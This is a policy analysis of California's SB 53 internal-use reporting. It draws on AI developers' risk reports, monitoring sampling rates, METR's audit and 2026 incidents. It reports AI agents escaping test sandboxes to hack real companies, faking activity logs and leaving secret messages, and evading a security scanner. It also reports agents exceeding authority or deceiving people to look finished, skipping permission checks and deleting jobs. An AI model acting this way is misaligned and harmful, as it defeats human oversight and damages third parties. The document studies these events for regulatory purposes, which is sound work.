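Zvi objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. Anthropic concedes that it could be wrong about those capabilities and that several of its other claims would then fail. Zvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble, because it had run evaluations in which models had unintended internet access and discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

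Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The blogger at ai.rud.is attributes the increase mainly to a British government test in which Mythos 5, without its usual safeguards, acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published, so the higher rating is mostly an allowance for uncertainty. A reader at Cal OES who received only the word "low" would not know that, or that Anthropic thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating.

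### How much internal use Anthropic monitors

Anthropic also argues that it would probably catch a misaligned model before it did catastrophic harm. A model would have to make several attempts, some of them would occur where the company monitors, and the company would detect at least one and respond. How convincing this is depends on how much the company monitors. According to ai.rud.is, two AI monitors check internal traffic after the fact, at these rates:

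| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | The model's output | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
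| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second automated stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

Suppose Anthropic picks exchanges at random and the monitor recognises any misbehaviour it reads. At the 25% rate, a model that misbehaved in ten exchanges would have a 94% chance of being caught at least once. At the 0.2% rate, the chance would be about 2%, and the model would have to misbehave in roughly 350 exchanges before the chance reached 50%. Monitoring is therefore likely to catch repeated misbehaviour by ordinary coding agents, but much less likely to catch a rare act elsewhere on the company's systems.

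In addition to the monitors, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to model weights. These measures could stop a theft even if no monitor had sampled the activity involved. Zvi remains unconvinced that the company could reliably prevent future models from copying themselves outside its systems.

Anthropic's long-term standard is much higher. Its policy describes an "eyes on everything" state in which the company would log all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It plans this for when AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, and in August it did not think it had reached that point.

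Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published seventeen days after the risk report, described further changes. They included a classifier that can block an agent's action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic had also run automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The August figures, which describe Anthropic's monitoring as of mid-July, may therefore have been out of date by September.

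### Failures that Anthropic disclosed

The risk report describes a case in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old, unrevised instructions, the agent started other agents with a setting that skips permission checks. Anthropic found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs.

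Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

The accident was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured and Anthropic had no evidence that the agent had deceived anyone. If the company assessed whether a similar accident could become catastrophic, it would have to give the state a summary of the assessment, but the summary could leave out the accident. The public got a detailed account that the law didn't clearly require Anthropic to give even to the state.

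Another failure involved contractors who rate models' answers for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them apart from deliberate safety tests. It also reasoned that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use.

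SB 53 does not make clear whether access of this kind counts as deployment or internal use. The contractors worked for outside vendors, but they used the models mainly to develop them, which the law excludes from deployment. A company could also argue that work by outsiders is not its own internal use. If so, neither a transparency report nor an internal-use summary would have to cover 50,000 people's access to models without biological safeguards. Although the Legislature didn't say so, the better reading is probably that the company was using its models internally through hired workers.

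In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach the model weights, so the part of SB 53's incident definition that covers unauthorised access to weights would not apply.

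### AI's share of the research

Anthropic's models wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed.

Under its policy, Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

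Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which the doubled rate would bring in one. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because extra work doesn't always produce proportional progress.

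The share of code that models write is a weak guide to how close a company is to the threshold, because people can still choose every experiment when models write most of the code, and a model might need little code to choose experiments itself. Anthropic was less confident than before in its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The February edition relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) criticised.

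SB 53 does not specifically require a summary to include such figures, so officials tracking the automation of research could learn more from Anthropic's voluntary reports than from a brief summary without those figures.

### What Anthropic withholds

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact sensitive details from risk reports, such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacted text that might help people misuse a model, or that might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. An internal stress-testing team could read the redacted passages. Anthropic has sometimes redacted whole sections. For example, the table of contents of its February report lists an appendix whose title is missing.

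The most important redactions in the August report concern monitoring. Anthropic said publicly that its monitoring system doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data, because a model that had read about gaps in its own monitoring would find them easier to exploit.

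The best reason for a confidential channel may be that a developer could use its summary to tell Cal OES about a gap without also revealing it to future models. Nobody made this argument at the September 2025 hearing on SB 53.

Anthropic also redacted the caveats on six of the ten controls that protect its model weights, without identifying the six. It said that the protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer could currently stop them. Withholding the caveats seems reasonable, because a thief would learn more from them than from that general admission.

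Some outsiders have seen text redacted from the public reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the February report with five passages that the public version lacks. Zvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August edition but had not.

### System cards and risk reports compared

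System cards and Anthropic's risk reports can both contain facts about internal use. A system card describes a model that its developer is releasing, while a risk report covers Anthropic's systems more broadly as of a particular date.

| Fact about internal use | Where Anthropic published it |
|---|---|
| Staff began using an early Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 | Mythos Preview system card |
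| A 24-hour alignment review came before wide internal use | Mythos Preview system card |
| The company kept Models 1 and 2 inside | August risk report |
| Staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation | August risk report |
| The share of traffic monitored ranged from 0.02% to all of it | August risk report |
| Some agents ran without permission checks on a sensitive cluster | August risk report |

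The dates in the system card show how long Mythos Preview was in use before the public knew about it. The risk report is more useful for judging what could go wrong during such a period. From a summary that combined both kinds of fact, Cal OES would learn when the company started using each model, what the model could access, and how closely it was monitored.

Anthropic's published view of the risk also changed. In February it rated the risk from misalignment "very low". In April it kept that rating for Mythos Preview, but said that the risk was higher than for earlier models and that it would need to speed up its precautions to keep risks low. In June it released a system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. It at first called the risk "low" in the card's summary, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. In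 the August report, published fifty days after the correction, it rated the risk "low".

The correction was probably an editing matter, but it shows how little a reader can learn from a one-word rating. In August, the company deliberately gave the same rating that it had given by mistake in June. Without the reasons for a rating, Cal OES could not tell whether a change between quarters meant that the models had become more dangerous, the company had become less certain, or someone had made an error.

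### What a summary could add

A developer could use a summary to tell Cal OES about internal models that the public reports leave out. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions, but the August report mentions only two unreleased models. If the company assessed the catastrophic risk of using the others, it could name them in a summary and say when staff first used them and what the models could access.

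A summary could also include the number of times internal models acted outside their authorised containers, the sealed-off environments in which they are supposed to run. In a letter of 2 September 2026, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not answered a question about how often internally deployed models had done this. The count would need context, since a company that looks harder will find more cases, but Cal OES could compare it with the company's count for the previous quarter.

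A third addition would be a conclusion based on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including for cyberattacks. The specific gaps in monitoring and the redacted caveats on weight security would help Cal OES judge how much to trust that conclusion.

A confidential summary could also be more current than the published report. The August report formally covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic also took account of the British test in late July, but had not yet read the transcripts. A summary filed in early October could have included anything the company had since learned from them. If Anthropic files every three months, Cal OES could receive two summaries in the six months between risk reports.

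But a company's summary can cover only what the company recorded. Anthropic, for example, has no monitoring record of the agent that deleted the computing jobs, so it could not give Cal OES a firmer account of what the agent was trying to do than it gave the public.

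## What outside reviews and incidents have shown

In 2026, the public also learned about internal use from an outside assessment of four companies and from three disclosures OpenAI and Anthropic made in July after their models misbehaved. SB 53 required none of these publications. In most of these cases, only the internal-use summary, among the law's channels, might have alerted the state beforehand, and it would probably have missed much of what went wrong.

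### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, a nonprofit, published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how they used the models internally. METR could also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

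METR examined whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that run them. Its main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It looked at what harm agents could do, why they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information to judge what agents could do. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

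METR's evidence on agents' possible motives included incidents the companies had privately reported to it. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The evidence on safeguards was mixed. The most advanced models had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a company that monitored this reasoning had a good chance of noticing trouble. The companies' monitors had caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality, and someone could disable or fool them.

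METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of its monitoring. The researcher acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

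According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised the nonprofit METR, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and one public report of more than 300 pages covering all of them. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR also relied partly on the companies' own statements, for example that they had not intentionally trained their models to make their reasoning look legible.

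SB 53 may entitle Cal OES to some of the information that the public did not see. The duty to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use is not limited to assessments that the developer made itself. Each company therefore seems to owe Cal OES a summary of its private METR report, if the report assessed that risk. A company could reply that METR studied loss of control in general and did not estimate whether it could cause harm on the scale the law specifies.

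### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes problems with an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

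In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed a public benchmark's instructions for participants to post to GitHub, a code-sharing website, and got around restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem and evaded a security scanner that had blocked it.

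OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the actions they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

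OpenAI gave no date for the pause, but access had been back for several weeks by 20 July, so the pause probably began by June. If the company files every three months from the day SB 53 took effect, it could have told Cal OES about the pause in its filing around 1 July, nearly three weeks before the public heard.

OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access. The next day, it disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked another company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the two incidents as separate, so both statements can be true. A summary that discussed only one model could likewise be accurate but omit a more serious problem with another.

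### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the break-in came from agents taking its own test of hacking ability. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

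KQED reports that the attackers took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, so the first public account came from the victim.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

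OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problems. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

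The attack led OpenAI to pause many training and evaluation workloads until it could move them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53.

Attorney General Rob Bonta also announced an investigation. This could give his office a specific need to know, which it might otherwise struggle to show if it wanted to read OpenAI's summaries.

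In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on 23 July of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

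In each incident, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did, and it attacked real organisations.

| Model | What happened | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
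| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond more appropriately, but cautions that three isolated incidents can't establish this. It thinks the breaches were closer to operational failure than misalignment, because the models were attempting their assigned task under a false belief. That seems fair for most of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

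The earliest incidents were in April, so Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to find them. The two affected organisations it had reached by publication had not noticed the intrusions either. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the breaches led to a temporary halt in training and to stronger security.

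### The three disclosures under SB 53

The table applies SB 53 to each event, assuming that all the models were above the compute threshold.

| Event | Was a transparency report due? | Was it a critical safety incident? | Should a summary have covered the risk beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | No, while it stayed inside the company | Probably not | Yes, if OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk of using it |
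| Attack on Hugging Face | Not for the unreleased model; for GPT-5.6 Sol, on deployment | No, according to Cal OES, though this is open to argument | Only if testing counts as internal use and OpenAI had assessed the risk |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Not for the research model; for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, on deployment | Almost certainly not | Only if testing counts as internal use and Anthropic had assessed the risk |

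Irregular's role did not make a transparency report due for Anthropic's research model, because access for evaluation is not deployment.

The long-running model is the clearest case for a summary, because OpenAI called the activity "internal use". But Cal OES would not have learned about the model's behaviour from a summary of the company's earlier evaluations, because those evaluations had missed it.

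The other two cases are harder because they happened during tests. A test of hacking ability measures what a model could do if someone used it for an attack. Assessing the test itself would mean considering whether the model might attack someone during it. A company could run the test without assessing its risks, and its summary might then describe the model as a capable hacker without mentioning that the test was dangerous.

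Anthropic's account suggests that this danger was easy to overlook. The company wrote that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk, and that it needs to change how it models such threats. It also didn't know that the internet connection was open, so if it had assessed the tests beforehand, it would probably have assumed that the models were contained.

### The gap in the incident definition

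Every kind of critical safety incident under SB 53 requires actual harm, except a model's deception of its developer. None of the July disclosures described a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A company could lose control of an agent for weeks, discover the problem and shut the agent down without having to file an incident report with Cal OES, if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived the company in the way the law describes.

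The definition is narrow even for stolen models. The theft of a model's weights would not qualify under the clause on weights if it caused only financial loss. The Legislature used a broader definition for whistleblowers in the same Act, which counts property damage from such a theft. A company might therefore have nothing to report about a theft that SB 53 treats as a critical safety incident for an employee whose job is to manage these risks.

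The definition fits internal events poorly, perhaps because the Legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts". A serious failure in a model that already has customers is likely to harm someone outside the company, while a failure during internal use can reveal a great deal about the danger before it harms anyone.

Only the clause on deception might have applied in July. It excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing hacking ability and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, does not seem to have designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

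Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the attack might meet one or more of the clause's requirements but doubted that it met them all. They noted that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later finding that the agents faked parts of their logs makes deception easier to establish. Whether the attack showed materially increased catastrophic risk is still a matter of judgement, since it caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm.

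At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood published their findings later that month, so his statement does not show how Cal OES would treat the evidence about the logs.

The deception requirement is also hard to apply to OpenAI's long-running model. The model evaded a scanner, one of the company's controls, but openly told the user what it was doing. This could count as deceiving the scanner, but it is less clear that the model deceived OpenAI. Anthropic's breaches fit the category even less well, because the company found no deliberate attempt to escape the test.

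When a model is unreleased and its failure does not qualify as a critical safety incident, the summary may be the only document about that model that SB 53 requires. The developer need not mention the model in its public framework, or mention in the summary an incident it never assessed. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered by assessments gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements.

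Summaries filed after these events could be more informative than those filed before. OpenAI tested its new safeguards before restoring access to the long-running model, and those tests may count as an assessment of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. If OpenAI assessed the implications for its own use of Astra, it owed Cal OES a summary.

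The governor has since recommended wider incident reporting, which could alert Cal OES to an event even if the developer had made no assessment.

### Whether the companies told Cal OES

No public statement seems to show whether OpenAI or Anthropic voluntarily reported any of these events to Cal OES or mentioned them in a summary. Snow's remark was only about whether OpenAI had to report the hack. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which leaves the same question open.

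An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the Hugging Face attack, KQED reported. The published remark does not name them, so it is unclear whether Cal OES was among them.

The agenda for the August hearing, California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), listed Anthropic and OpenAI in one session and Cal OES in the next, which gave legislators a chance to question them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark shows that, seven months after the duties began, a senior legislator responsible for the subject did not know whether companies had filed, but it doesn't show that any had failed to.

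### What an outside reviewer can check

When a developer states in a summary to Cal OES that it monitors its agents, an outside reviewer can test that monitoring by trying to fool it. METR's test at Anthropic found weaknesses the company had not known about, so even an honest summary would have omitted them. At OpenAI, outside investigators could study what the agents did during an attack instead of relying only on the company's account.

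Reviewers who work inside a company can also follow a safeguard from beginning to end. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they check whether monitors cover the most consequential work, whether staff review and escalate the warnings properly, and whether agents can bypass limits on their permissions. A reviewer could, for example, pick several past warnings and find out what staff did about each, which Cal OES can't do with a summary alone.

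Assessing several companies also makes them easier to compare. METR examined all four for the same kind of risk, while SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and describe the results in its own terms.

A reviewer can verify only what the company allows. METR and Redwood could describe how the agents behaved during the 18 days they examined, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have acted on the signs it saw in May. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode praised their work but noted that it barely dealt with OpenAI's failures as an organisation. The investigators disclosed these limits, so an official reading their report would know about them, but SB 53 does not require a developer to list in its summary the questions it chose not to investigate.

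Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have since promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. California does not require such access. Illinois, unlike California, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its AI safety law.

When Anthropic disclosed its three breaches, it was discussing a review in which METR would receive every transcript and some access to the models involved. That access would let METR run the models itself, which it could not do with the model in the Hugging Face investigation.

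## What a useful summary would contain

SB 53 doesn't list what an internal-use summary must contain. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed contents for one. Delaney and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want developers to argue that their riskiest internal models are safe enough to use. Charnock and colleagues, of the Berkeley research programme MATS, want developers to answer a list of questions about how they use their models. Both groups also had New York and the EU in mind. Neither proposal is binding, and both go far beyond what SB 53 requires.

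### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Delaney and colleagues base their report on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The safety case has to address two threats: a model that acts harmfully on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or maliciously alters a model. The proposal does not cover a model's unintentional mistakes, such as faulty code for a task beyond its ability.

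For each threat, the developer considers means (whether the model or person could do the harm without detection), motive (whether they are inclined to do it) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would allow it). The table lists the main evidence requested in the proposal.

| | A model acting on its own | An insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on tests of AI research, software engineering, hacking and persuasion; its contribution to real research; its ability to reason or act without leaving readable traces | How much more it helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
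| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; internal signs of deception; misbehaviour in real use | Background checks; breaches of security rules; how the company handles worrying behaviour, and how many people it has flagged |
| Opportunity | What the model does and can access; how much of its code goes into use without human review; the share of known bad behaviour that monitors catch; tests in which models try to defeat the controls | The number of people at each level of access, including to helpful-only versions and weights; logging; barriers to copying; defences against coercion |

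Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to become outdated soonest, because a model that is too weak to do harm this year may not be next year. Arguments about opportunity depend on controls that can fail in unforeseen ways, so the company should keep testing them with its own attacks. In the long run they expect motive to matter most, since a capable model in wide use will have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes fake good behaviour. The proposal therefore asks for evidence on all three factors, so that the case still holds if one argument fails.

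The section on a model's motives would have covered much of what went wrong in 2026. Delaney and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for reporting misbehaviour, so that any attempt at an unauthorised action counts, harmful or not. The incidents involving OpenAI's long-running model and the Anthropic agent that deleted computing jobs would both qualify, though probably neither was a critical safety incident. If another company's model showed serious misalignment, a developer would also have to explain why its own should not be expected to do the same. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, that would arguably have required every filer to do what Anthropic did voluntarily when it found its three breaches.

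Under the proposal, the developer has to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. This fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk mostly doesn't depend on such a comparison. If public models could already help cause a disaster, an internal model might add little to the danger and still pose a "foreseeable and material" risk. A summary for Cal OES would need to state the overall risk as well as the added risk.

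### When a report would be due

Under this proposal, a developer reports in detail on a system that is riskier than anything it has released. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out, for example if it reasons in strings of numbers instead of a human language. If several such models are similar, the developer can report on the riskiest one and explain why the same argument covers the rest.

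The developer sends an update within 14 days if means, motive or opportunity has increased enough to undermine its last safety case, or if there has been a significant incident it did not expect. Otherwise it reports every three months, mainly to catch many small changes that have added up to a large one.

Under this deadline, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which staff first used on 24 February, would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Under SB 53's default schedule, the first filing to cover the model might not have come until late May. Even with the earlier deadline, staff could have used the model for two weeks before any regulator heard about it.

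The 14-day rule also relies on the company to recognise that its own argument has failed, which is easier if the argument was specific. A company that claimed only to have "appropriate safeguards" might never find anything that contradicted that claim.

### The annex on insiders

Delaney and colleagues recommend putting the material on insiders in a separate confidential annex, because details of vetting, access and monitoring would show a dishonest employee how to avoid detection. They compare this material to the results of penetration tests, in which hired attackers probe a company's defences. Companies rarely publish those results, for the same reason.

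Although SB 53 already makes the whole summary confidential, separating the annex would let the company restrict it to fewer of its own staff and let Cal OES apply the need-to-know rule to each part separately. It would also make the rest of the summary easier to publish.

The annex goes further beyond current industry practice than any other part of the proposal, and its treatment of employee-directed cyberattacks may also go beyond SB 53.

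### Answering a list of questions

Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into four categories and weigh the risks of answering each.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Risks of disclosure | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on a few tests of AI research; the share of internal computing that runs them; any large jump, for example in hacking | Competitors learn about strategy or a coming model, and may speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay; publish normalised figures |
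| Usage | The tasks; how long models work without human direction; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Reveals how the company works; high autonomy may attract criticism | Publish a broad account and give the details to regulators |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the company tested them; scores on tests for misalignment | Shows attackers and misaligned models where the gaps are | Describe training methods openly, but send details of safeguards through secure channels |
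| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; planned responses to worrying behaviour; who has access | Exposes weak processes, or discourages the company from looking for them | Publish a summary and keep fuller reviews confidential |

They recognise that companies may resist answering everything, so they name four priorities: what worrying behaviour the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ in capability from its public ones, what safety measures it has, and what share of the changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews.

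Only the review question needs a number as its answer. Charnock and colleagues think the number may belong in private filings because it could reveal gaps in oversight. It is a good example of something a company might reasonably tell Cal OES but not the public.

### Where the proposals differ

Both proposals call for many of the same facts, including test scores, access, monitoring and the results of attempts to defeat that monitoring. Under both, reports should be no more than three months apart. Charnock and colleagues approve of making reports longer when the risk has grown more.

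Charnock and colleagues disagree more with Delaney and colleagues about which models to cover. If a company has its ordinary commercial model write training data for a successor, Charnock and colleagues would want to know, because the task shapes the company's research. Delaney and colleagues would generally ask for little information, because the model is no riskier than one already on sale. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to report new uses of this kind even if the existing safety case seems to cover them. Charnock and colleagues' approach fits SB 53 better, since the statute makes no exception for released models.

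Charnock and colleagues ask only two things about insiders, who has access and what rules apply to staff, while Delaney and colleagues devote half of their framework to insiders.

The format matters too. In an argument, a developer can explain why it thinks the facts add up to a low risk, but an official needs time and expertise to judge it. Answers to standard questions are easier to compare between companies and quarters, but a company can answer every one without explaining why its model is safe. Cal OES asked to hire few people for this work, so a page of figures followed by a short argument would probably serve it best.

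### A specimen summary

The two summaries below concern an invented developer and an invented model, Alder-3. Here is the first:

> In the third quarter, the company assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, including Alder-3, under its frontier AI framework. It considered the models' capabilities, the possibility that a model might circumvent oversight, and the company's safeguards, including monitoring, access restrictions and regular review. The company concluded that catastrophic risk from internal use remains low. It will update its approach as capabilities develop.

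This summary would arguably satisfy SB 53. It identifies an assessment, describes what the assessment considered and gives the result. If each sentence is true, the summary would be hard to call misleading. But an official couldn't tell from it whether Alder-3 is new, how many people use the model or what the model can access. The company could send the same paragraph in January even if it had given the model much more autonomy.

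The second version covers the same assessment. All of its figures are invented.

> Staff began using Alder-3, an unreleased model, on 6 July. It replaced Alder-2 as the company's most capable internal model. It writes training code, generates training data and grades some safety tests. It can start jobs on the main training cluster but cannot read model weights.

| Invented figures | April to June (Alder-2) | July to September (Alder-3) |
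|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | 210 | 640 |
| Longest routine task without human direction | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Changes to training code that a person reviewed | 91% | 58% |
| Agent sessions that the monitor read | 20% | 20% |
| Planted sabotage that the monitor caught in sessions it read | 47 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Unauthorised actions found | 2 | 7 |

> The company rates the risk as low because Alder-3 cannot reach the weights and attempted no sabotage in 400 tests in which it appeared to be unwatched. The best argument against this rating is that Alder-3 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 31% of those cases. Four of the seven unauthorised actions were attempts to gain wider permissions, and all four failed. The company has not yet tested whether Alder-3 could skew the safety tests it grades, and will do so by 30 November. A separate annex covers insiders.

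An official could use these figures to estimate how likely sabotage is to go undetected. The monitor reads 20% of sessions and catches 82% of the sabotage in them, so it would catch a single act about 16% of the time. Human review used to make up for that. If reviewers notice all sabotage in the code they read, and choose that code independently of the monitor, the chance that one sabotaged change would escape both checks rose from about 7% in the spring (9% unreviewed × 81% missed by the monitor) to 35% in the summer (42% × 84%). The company's rating may still be right, but under these assumptions sabotage of the training code has become about five times as likely to escape detection.

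The official could ask why human review had fallen so far, although the company wouldn't have to answer. Comparing the figure with the company's published framework would be more powerful. If the company had promised in the framework that a person would review every change to training code, the 58% figure would be evidence of a violation, and the Attorney General would have a clear reason to read the summary.

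That is also why a company's lawyers might prefer the first version. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework and gives it no credit for volunteering the evidence.

### Trade secrets and security

Confidential filing addresses most of the worry about competitors, who won't see the summary unless it leaks. Some of the information is less secret than companies might claim. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic published its staff's estimate that Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, and in August it published its monitoring rates too.

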